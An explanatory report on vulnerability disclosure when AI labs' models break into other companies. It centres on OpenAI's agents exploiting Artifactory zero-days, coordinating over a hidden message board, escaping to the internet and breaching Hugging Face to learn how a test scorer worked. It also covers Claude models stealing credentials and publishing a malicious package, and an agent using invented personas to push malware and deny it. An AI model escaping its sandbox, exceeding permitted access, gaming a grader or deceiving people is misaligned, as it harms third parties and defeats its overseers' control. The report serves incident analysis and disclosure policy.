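# When an AI model exploits another company's software: who reports it, who answers for it and who gets credit

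## How software flaws are normally reported, and what changes when a lab's own model exploits one

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of dealing with a security flaw in someone else's software. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the public learns of the flaw when the fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes. The practice developed around human researchers who looked for flaws but did no damage with them. AI labs' models can now find flaws without a person's help, and can also exploit them. In July, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, reported that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in a program running on OpenAI's own machines and then broken into another company, Hugging Face.

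### Terms

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's security rules forbid, such as reading another customer's files. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) traces flaws to settings, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as programming mistakes. An exploit is software that uses a flaw, sometimes only to show that the flaw is real. The vendor is the company that makes and supplies the software. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not know about when someone finds or uses it, so no patch (an update that removes the flaw) exists yet.

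A public flaw normally has an identifier, such as CVE-2016-7613, in the list kept by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Each CVE record also includes a description and sometimes the finder's name. Most records carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an estimate of how much harm the flaw could do and how easily. The score applies to the product in general, but Householder and colleagues point out that a flaw may be exploitable only in a particular configuration, so not every customer's copy is necessarily open to attack. Customers learn from the vendor's security advisory what is flawed, which versions are affected and what to install.

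How fast a patch takes effect depends on who runs the software. A cloud service runs on the vendor's machines, so the vendor can fix it for most customers at once, often without any public notice. Self-hosted software runs on the customer's machines, so the vendor can only offer the patch, and each operator (an organisation that runs a copy and controls its settings) has to install it. In the meantime, attackers compare the new version with the old one to work out what the vendor fixed. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026), writing for Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, judges that language models have made this so much faster that defenders should be prepared for exploitation as soon as a patch is out.

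### The ordinary procedure

In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), five government and national security centres from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands set out the steps for reporting software flaws. The vendor starts before anyone has found a flaw, by publishing a policy on what researchers may test, what they must not do and where they should send a report.

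The finder then sends a private report with a summary of the flaw, an assessment of its impact and, ideally, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration). CISA wants these reports kept out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. The vendor acknowledges the report, for example within two or three business days, then confirms that the flaw exists and decides how urgent it is. Its developers write a patch or recommend a settings change that reduces the risk. CISA advises them to look for similar flaws and to let the finder check the result.

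The finder and the vendor keep the flaw secret until an agreed date, which is called an embargo. On that date, the vendor publishes the CVE record and an advisory. The vendor should use the advisory to tell customers which versions are affected, how to remedy the flaw, whether anyone has exploited it and what traces an intruder would leave. The vendor should also credit the finder, if the finder agrees.

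Public credit is a common reward for following the procedure. In a survey that Householder and colleagues cite, only 15 percent of researchers expected payment, while 60 percent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor. CISA therefore asks vendors to promise a "safe harbor", which means treating research within their policy as authorised and not suing over it.

Some vendors never answer reports. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988. Its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* regards a vendor as unresponsive after at least two weeks of silence if either the agreed date has passed or, when nobody set a date, six weeks have passed since the vendor's last reply. The finder may then publish alone or ask an outside coordinator to take over.

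### Where the deadlines came from

In the 1990s, security researchers complained that vendors were not acting on their reports. Many turned to full disclosure, immediately publishing everything they had found on mailing lists such as Bugtraq to warn customers and force vendors to act. Vendors objected that this helped attackers before a fix was available. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise policy on Bugtraq. It would publish flaws 45 days after they were first reported to it, whether or not a patch existed, but would change the date in special cases such as active exploitation, the use of a flaw against real systems without their owners' permission.

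People who wanted no delay criticised the compromise. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he also granted that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps. CERT/CC has kept the 45-day limit. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that large organisations already find 45 days hard and would not move faster under a shorter limit. It also argues against waiting indefinitely for a patch, because researchers who see no responsible publication tend to publish by themselves to force the vendor to act.

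For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when flaws were disclosed. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero gave vendors 90 days instead. By July 2025 it had applied that limit to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years. These figures may slightly overstate how well deadlines work, because Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. From 2021 the team also waited 30 days after a patch before publishing details, so that customers could install it. Silvanovich now calls that wait meaningless. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the 90-day limit will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

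Any of these deadlines gives the vendor time to fix its product before most attackers hear of the flaw, and tells the finder when the flaw can be made public. Customers get the warning and the fix together. Until then they unknowingly run flawed software, which is tolerable only while no attacker knows about the flaw either. Embargoes often fail. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, the security blogger Jericho describes how an embargo on a Linux flaw broke in May 2026, when an outsider noticed a fix in the project's public code, worked out what it was for and published a working exploit five days before the agreed date. Jericho expects more failures as AI tools lead several people to the same flaw at about the same time.

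### Who takes part

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists five main roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure: finder, reporter, vendor, deployer (the operator) and coordinator. The finder and the reporter are usually the same person. An intrusion involves two more parties, the organisation that suffered it and the authorities.

| Role | In ordinary research | When a lab's model exploits a flaw |
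|---|---|---|
| Finder | An outside researcher | The lab's model; the staff may learn of the flaw only later |
| Vendor | The maker of the software, or the maintainer if it is open source | The same |
| Operator | Every organisation that runs a copy | The same, and often the lab itself |
| Affected third party | None | An organisation, other than the lab and the vendor, whose systems or accounts the model entered without permission |
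| Outside coordinator | CERT/CC, CISA or another national centre, if the parties want help | The same, with more parties to bring together |
| Authority | Seldom involved | Regulators or police with an interest in the intrusion |

One party often holds several roles, and CERT/CC doesn't consider that a problem. A cloud provider may be both vendor and operator, and CERT/CC itself has filled all five roles over the years. In each of these combinations, the party is helping to fix the flaw.

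The ordinary procedure also assumes that the finder has harmed nobody. CISA tells vendors to let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it, and suggests that vendors forbid them to copy or delete data, change the system or enter it repeatedly. With self-hosted software, a researcher can stay well within those limits by testing a private copy. A lab that runs its own copy has likewise harmed nobody until its model uses the flaw to enter someone else's systems. The vendor's safe harbour then gives the lab little protection, because it covers research within the vendor's policy and the vendor cannot give permission on behalf of another company.

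When a lab's own model exploits a flaw, the lab may be finder, operator and source of the attack at once, and its interests conflict. As a customer it wants the patch soon, and as the finder it might expect credit. As the source of the attack it has a motive to say little, yet its records hold much of the evidence that everyone else needs. The distinction between finder and reporter, a formality when one researcher is both, also becomes a practical problem, because a model can find and use a flaw without reporting it to anyone. The report then has to wait until a person at the lab notices.

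### A report of the flaw and a report of the incident

Householder and colleagues distinguish vulnerability response, which deals with flaws in products, from incident response, which also covers events such as network intrusions. They define an incident as a violation or attempted violation of a security policy, so it need not involve a flaw. CERT/CC applies the distinction to researchers who break a vendor's rules. The vendor should ask whether there is a flaw to repair and, separately, whether the finder's conduct was an incident. If the flaw is real, the vendor repairs and publishes it as usual, whatever it thinks of the finder. CERT/CC also recommends some leniency, because a person who reports a flaw probably means well. That is sensible advice when the finder has broken the vendor's own rules, but a vendor cannot forgive an intrusion into another company.

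Two reports are therefore needed when a lab's model exploits a zero-day and enters another organisation's systems. The flaw report goes to the vendor. It identifies the product and version and explains how to reproduce the problem. Keeping it secret for a time is useful because these details would also help an attacker. The incident report goes to the authorities and the organisations whose systems the model entered. It sets out which systems and accounts the model reached, when, and what it took or changed. Speed matters most here, because stolen passwords keep working until someone changes them and logs may not last.

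CERT/CC calls an embargo "effectively moot" once attackers are using a flaw. Its *Active Exploitation* recommends telling the public what is known as soon as possible, even without a patch. Google leaves more room for delay. Project Zero cuts its deadline to seven days for a flaw under attack, but four of the ten extensions Google had granted by 2025 were for such flaws.

CERT/CC assumes an adversary who already knows about the flaw and will keep using it. If the only known user is a model that the lab has since switched off, the case for immediate public disclosure is weaker, and a short embargo may still protect other operators. The lab has just as much reason to tell the organisation whose systems the model entered. It also cannot count on the flaw staying secret for long, because traces of the attack are now on another company's machines and someone else's model may find the same flaw.

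An invented case shows how the two reports can conflict. On a Monday, staff at a lab read the records of a weekend test and find that their model used a previously unknown flaw in a file-sharing program, first on the lab's own copy and then on a regional hospital's, where it took a list of staff passwords. The vendor hears of the flaw the same day and needs ten days to write a patch. About 4,000 other organisations run the program.

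Silence until the patch is ready looks safer for those 4,000, but it is dangerous for the hospital, because the passwords still work, the way in is still open, and nobody there has a reason to look. If the lab tells the hospital everything, though, the hospital will call in investigators, lawyers, an insurer and perhaps a regulator, who will each learn how the flaw works more than a week before anyone can install a patch.

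The lab can split the information between the hospital and the vendor. On Monday it gives the hospital the server's name, the hours of the intrusion and the list of stolen passwords, and asks it to take the program offline. It gives the technical details only to the vendor. The hospital can act within the hour, but it cannot easily tell whether another intruder used the same flaw a month earlier, because without the technical details its investigators don't know what traces to look for. The request to take the program offline also reveals which product has the flaw. As late as 2025, Project Zero thought such a hint nearly worthless to attackers, since all complex software has flaws. But Silvanovich now reports several finds a week in products where the team used to make a few a year, and an attacker with similar tools could do much more with a product's name.

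## The 2026 case: OpenAI, JFrog and Hugging Face

The lab in the invented hospital case learned within a day or two which organisation its model had entered, but OpenAI took longer. Its models' intrusion into Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly but could not identify the attacker. OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests on 20 July. Two weeks earlier, it had reported a flaw to the vendor, when the only damage it had found was on its own machines.

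Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. JFrog makes Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages and supplies them on request. OpenAI ran its own installation so that models in training and testing could install software without a direct connection to the internet. The models worked as agents, each carrying out a long task by itself by issuing commands and reading the results. Many of them were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model finds and exploits flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Over about seven weeks, the agents exploited several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and so reached the internet.

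The main evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

### Early signs inside OpenAI

In May, some agents that lacked files they needed for their tasks left notes in Artifactory asking for them. Other agents found the notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet for the first time. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw internet access that the company did not allow. OpenAI does not say in its report whether the team told anyone or looked for the cause. The team may not have suspected a flaw, because other agents reached the internet the same day through a service that OpenAI provided for limited browsing.

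Those other agents, which also ran on OpenAI's models, found six publicly exposed access tokens of Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. This happened more than six weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

On 11 June, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model, according to the blogger Willison (2026). His chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI never intended to release the model, which later did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

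On Friday 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Scanning a network is roughly what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test, so the staff may have thought the test was working as intended.

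The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days, and OpenAI discovered it because of an outage. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 5 July, and the responders who were restoring Artifactory opened a security incident. They found unauthorised user accounts and add-ons, took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

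OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating. Responders had identified the board more than a week earlier, on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the run on 27 June would have given investigators more time to study the message board before the next round of tests. It would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, for which the agents used different flaws.

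### The first report to JFrog

On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw from 26 June. It reported the flaw but not the incident. This followed the ordinary procedure fairly closely, except that OpenAI's own models had been exploiting the flaw for ten days. OpenAI describes a single flaw in this first report and gives no separate date for telling JFrog about the one from 26 May.

OpenAI also rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the vulnerable functions and removed a shared credential that the agents had used to gain control. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again.

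The rebuilding had blocked the flaw that OpenAI knew about, but the agents went on to use others that OpenAI had not yet noticed. During the attack on Hugging Face, JFrog therefore had a report only about the blocked flaw.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Once on the internet, the agents searched Hugging Face for material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on a new message board in Artifactory. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent obtained confidential settings and credentials from one of the machines that run Hugging Face's public service. OpenAI treats this as the first confirmed disclosure from inside Hugging Face's systems. By that afternoon, the agents were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several of Hugging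 Face's clusters (groups of computers managed together).

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, later examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 700 agents took part, out of roughly 1,200 that used the message board. OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. In hindsight, the company estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

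Hugging Face detected the attack, but not right away. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system that sorts security warnings and connected several of them. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later findings by the IT company noze, says that several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but the system did not rank them as urgent enough or combine them at the time. Hugging Face's security team eventually cut the agents' network access. The last action it recorded was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July.

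Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, two days before the first breach in OpenAI's account. Its timeline includes the agents' preparations on a third company's machines, which they used as a base. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the whole period. According to noze, 44 percent of them took place on 11 July.

### What the agents took

Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives the company's fuller account of the damage. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), quotes its summary. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, another cybersecurity test. The agents also read some technical records of customers' searches within datasets. Hugging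 Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages, or on Spaces, the applications that users host on its site.

The agents got much further into the company's internal systems. OpenAI reports that they:

- ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's public service;
- took full control of at least one production machine;
- downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code;
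- obtained credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and workplace messaging, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services.

The agents also copied rows from a private dataset into a public one and uploaded an encrypted copy of a private test archive to another public dataset. Other people could in principle have downloaded these copies. OpenAI mentions several private datasets that the agents took rows or files from, but does not match them to the five on Hugging Face's list.

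The agents could have done more damage. On 13 July, they altered a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI says the proposal was closed without entering any release. According to noze, Hugging Face's review confirmed that the agents could write to its code but found no unauthorised changes. The two accounts are consistent if the review covered only the code that remained afterwards, because the altered branch no longer existed.

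The agents' goal may explain why they took so little customer data despite their wide access. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted the answers to the test they were taking. Wijk and colleagues disagree, because they found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, before attacking Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning showed that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. In either case, the agents were looking for test material, and most customers' data was of no use for that.

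Hugging Face had good evidence for its account. While stopping the attack, it recovered some of the agents' logs from the machine they had used as a base and compared them with its own records. noze points out that this is still the victim's report, without independent forensic confirmation. OpenAI investigated from the attacking side, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. OpenAI's longer list of internal systems does not contradict Hugging Face's conclusion about customers.

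OpenAI also says that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. The agents had used a few accounts on other services too, and in late July OpenAI was still notifying those services.

### A notice about an unknown attacker

In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from beginning to end. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers or partners. It had already closed the entry points, replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens.

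Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. It considered either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Both possibilities suggested that an outsider had deliberately attacked the company. Hugging Face did not mention the possibility that a lab was testing its own unreleased model. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, did not identify the attacker either.

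OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, read about the breach and contacted the company on 17 July to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. (This date comes from OpenAI's written report; Willison gives 16 July.) Neither company recognised that OpenAI was responsible for the attack, and OpenAI was still running its ExploitGym tests.

### How the two companies found the link

The alert that led OpenAI to the answer had no obvious connection with Hugging Face. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory in the research network. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. That afternoon they gained control of the machine running Artifactory and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37.

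The responders discovered that the agents had been using someone's account on an outside storage service to keep files. OpenAI refers to this service only as "Organization 1". On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own breach, so the keys that OpenAI's agents had collected were the same ones that Hugging Face's unknown attacker had stolen. Hugging Face also reported that its investigators had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These two findings made it very unlikely that the matching credentials had an innocent explanation, such as two intruders finding the same leaked keys.

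Each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, although it is unclear when its investigators found the name or whether they recognised it. OpenAI had the stolen credentials and the agents' records, but had not connected them with the attack in the news. The companies made the connection because OpenAI followed the usual practice of warning the owner of a leaked password, and the owner told OpenAI what had already happened to it.

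OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its own agents were probably responsible. It also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment off from Artifactory. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work with the experimental model's family, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

### From the first announcement to the full report

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. It named Hugging Face but not JFrog, and described Artifactory only as third-party software that supplied packages to its test environment. It said it had reported the flaw to the vendor and was working with them on a patch. Other organisations that ran Artifactory could not tell from the announcement that they were using the affected product.

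They could find out on 27 July, when JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirmed that the flaws were in self-hosted Artifactory and pointed customers to a fixed version. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a blog post that shares its title with Hugging Face's timeline, Willison (2026) counted eight CVE records in the release notes that credited OpenAI staff. OpenAI added Artifactory's name to its announcement on 28 July and said the next day that METR and Redwood Research would review the models' behaviour.

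The review appeared on 26 August, together with OpenAI's technical report. The Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) highlighted as a main finding that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

The review does not independently confirm that timing. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, almost all from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. They did not see the company's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but the dates on which OpenAI's staff received alerts, made decisions and contacted JFrog come from OpenAI's account. JFrog confirms in its post that it received a report but does not say when.

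### How long each step took

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents first use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | 6 July: OpenAI first reports a flaw to JFrog | 41 |
| 26 June: agents first use the flaw that OpenAI reported on 6 July | 6 July: OpenAI reports it | 10 |
| 6 July: OpenAI first reports a flaw to JFrog | 27 July: JFrog tells the public | 21 |
| 13 July: the attack on Hugging Face ends | 20 July: OpenAI discovers that its agents were responsible | 7 |
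| 16 July: Hugging Face announces the breach | 21 July: OpenAI announces that its models caused it | 5 |

These figures are easy to misread because OpenAI reported several flaws at different times. Only the 10-day figure measures the time from the first use of a flaw to the report of that same flaw. The 41-day figure starts with one flaw and ends with the report of another. If OpenAI told JFrog about the May flaw only after 6 July, JFrog waited more than 41 days for that report.

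The 21 days also do not show how long JFrog needed to fix any particular flaw, because its announcement covered several flaws and OpenAI found some of them well after 6 July. By 21 July, OpenAI had reported the flaw that the agents used to reach the internet before attacking Hugging Face, so JFrog had that report for at least six days before its announcement. The public dates do not show exactly how long.

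OpenAI announced its role in the incident five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. This was a delay in disclosing the incident, not a flaw in Artifactory. For the first four days, OpenAI did not know that it was responsible. It told Hugging Face the day it found out and the public the day after. Hugging Face was late to learn who had attacked it mostly because OpenAI had failed to notice what its own agents were doing.

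## How other AI-driven incidents were disclosed

In July, OpenAI owed JFrog a report about the flaws and Hugging Face a report about the break-in, because its own models had broken in and had used previously unknown flaws to do it. Four other disclosures from 2026 show who needs to be told when one of those facts is different. If somebody else's model found the flaw, a company that comes across it can report it to the vendor as any outside researcher would. If a lab's model got in through a weak password, no vendor has anything to fix, and the organisation it entered may be the only one that can act.

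### A new flaw, but someone else's model

Google was a third party in the earliest of the four cases, which it described on 11 May in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its researchers had found an exploit that a criminal group planned to use on a large scale. The exploit used a zero-day in a popular open-source system administration tool to let someone with a valid password skip the second login step.

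Google's researchers had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They did not think the model was Google's Gemini. Google had only the finished exploit to examine, whereas in the other cases a lab or tester could read records of what its model had done.

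Google told the tool's maintainer about the flaw, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that a patch followed. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. This was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Google had harmed nobody and knew of no victim, so reporting the flaw was enough.

In its public account, Google did not name the tool, its maintainer, the criminals or the AI model, and gave no dates for finding or reporting the flaw. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, Google chose to withhold the tool's name. This protects users before a patch exists, but afterwards someone who runs the tool can read Google's warning without realising that the update is urgent. The maintainer may have told its users separately, but outsiders cannot check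 this without knowing the tool's name.

### A lab's own model, but no new flaw

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

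All three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for labs. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, then used credentials stolen from a security company that had installed it. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

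Anthropic says that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. The operator has to fix weaknesses like these itself. No vendor prepares a patch, and there is normally no public CVE record or advisory. When OpenAI left Artifactory's name out of its first announcement, outsiders could still find clues in JFrog's release notes. Anthropic's incidents would probably have left no similar public record. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have found out about them if Anthropic had said nothing.

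Anthropic moved fairly quickly once it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by Friday. On Monday it contacted Irregular and tried to contact the affected organisations, one of which it was still trying to reach when it published. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one organisation had gone about three months or more without a warning.

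It is hard to tell how many organisations needed to be notified. The package was available on PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic counted the security company as one of three affected organisations and told PyPI's staff what to look for, but did not say in July whether it had traced the owners of the other systems.

The first search also overlooked a set of test runs, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for a review that METR had not yet begun. In one of the runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude examined the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Anthropic disclosed the January incident and the wider search on 9 September in *An alignment assessment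 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and said that it had notified everyone affected. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* noted that Anthropic gave few other details about the incident.

Anthropic had meanwhile changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to do what its developers intend). By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both kinds of failure. It thought the models had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that their targets were real.

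The same post sets out the practices Anthropic now asks of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should normally block internet access, check before each test that the block works, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor it while it runs. If the model goes beyond its permitted limits, a person should receive an alert and the test should end. The practices set no time limit for telling an organisation that a model has broken into its systems.

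### When an outside tester runs the model

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's tests. Anthropic had contacted Irregular about Claude two days earlier, but neither company says that this prompted Irregular's message to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) explained in a statement on 4 August that a fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and then found and used credentials to operate it.

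OpenAI stressed that the model had needed only a basic security weakness, not a zero-day. There was again no vendor to inform. OpenAI says the affected third parties have been notified, but does not say who notified them or when.

Anthropic's most serious incident also began with an Irregular test in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Neither lab named the site, so outsiders cannot count the victims or tell whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into the same company. Withholding the name makes sense because identifying a company with weak security could invite more attacks.

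The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was instead reporting on other organisations' models. It had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), also dated 4 August, disclosed that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

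In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It invented people to vouch for the change, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. The agents relied mainly on deceiving people, and AISI and OpenAI reported no new flaw in anyone's software.

AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. By then, the agent's targets may already have known that something was wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which an outside user publicly warns that the proposed code is malware. The agent denied the accusation and used a second false identity to support the denial, so it must still have been running when the warning appeared.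 As at Hugging Face, the targets could tell they were under attack without knowing who was responsible.

AISI told several parties, at different speeds:

- On 28 July it briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities, according to the legal news service Out-Law.
- Before publishing, it told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and contact the users they had approached.
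- On 3 August it told OpenAI, six days after detecting the activity and one day before publishing.

A tester has good reason to involve the lab sooner, since it may have better evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the incidents in August and noted that AISI could see only summaries of the models' reasoning, which may be less faithful than the original. Anthropic had the full reasoning for the incidents it had found itself. The difference matters because AISI could not establish whether or when the agent realised it was dealing with real people.

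AISI was more open than OpenAI about who was involved. It named both labs and GitHub, but not the open-source project or the individuals. OpenAI referred to Anthropic only as "another lab". AISI also published some of the instructions it had given the agents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their incidents, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an article on the website of Schneier, a security writer. Instructions help outsiders judge how far a model exceeded its task. AISI had told the agents which networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

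### A break-in without a known victim

XBOW's agents search clients' systems for security holes, with the clients' permission. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the company said one of them had done something similar in its own laboratory about seven months earlier. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported that XBOW had forgotten to switch on its safeguards and that the agent broke into a system and stole credentials. It then used them to explore the target's Slack workspace and cloud accounts.

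XBOW says in *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in "happened inside a lab", and mentions no outside victim. It does not say who owned the accounts. If some belonged to another organisation, disclosing the break-in after seven months was very late, but if XBOW owned the system and all the accounts, there was no delay because it had nobody else to notify.

XBOW's post also does not identify the flaw. If it was a zero-day in another company's product, XBOW should have reported it to the vendor, even if the agent had touched only XBOW's machines. OpenAI's first report to JFrog was of this kind. The post promoted XBOW's safety controls, so the company had a commercial reason to mention the incident but little reason to document it.

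### The five cases compared

OpenAI's statement of 4 August covers two incidents, which have separate rows in the table. The publication times start when the publishing organisation learned that its own model, or one it was testing, was responsible.

| Incident | Own model? | New flaw? | Who detected it | Who was told privately | Time to publication | Left unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Hugging Face; OpenAI later found the cause | JFrog, Hugging Face | 1 day | JFrog, for the first week |
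| AISI's tests | No, Anthropic's and OpenAI's | None reported | AISI | UK authorities, GitHub and its users, OpenAI | 7 days | The open-source project and the people targeted |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Yes, run by Irregular | No | Irregular | OpenAI, affected third parties | 6 days | The website |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Anthropic | Irregular, affected organisations, PyPI | 6 days for three incidents; at least 9 for the fourth | The organisations |
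| XBOW | Yes, its own agent | Not stated | XBOW | Nobody mentioned | About 7 months | The system's owner and the flaw |
| Google | No, criminals used an unknown model | Yes | Google | The tool's maintainer | Not stated | The tool, maintainer, criminals and model |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI generally published within a week of learning what had happened. Most of the delay came before anyone had noticed the incidents. OpenAI had little choice about going public because its victim had already announced the attack, whereas Anthropic and AISI disclosed incidents that outsiders might never have traced to them.

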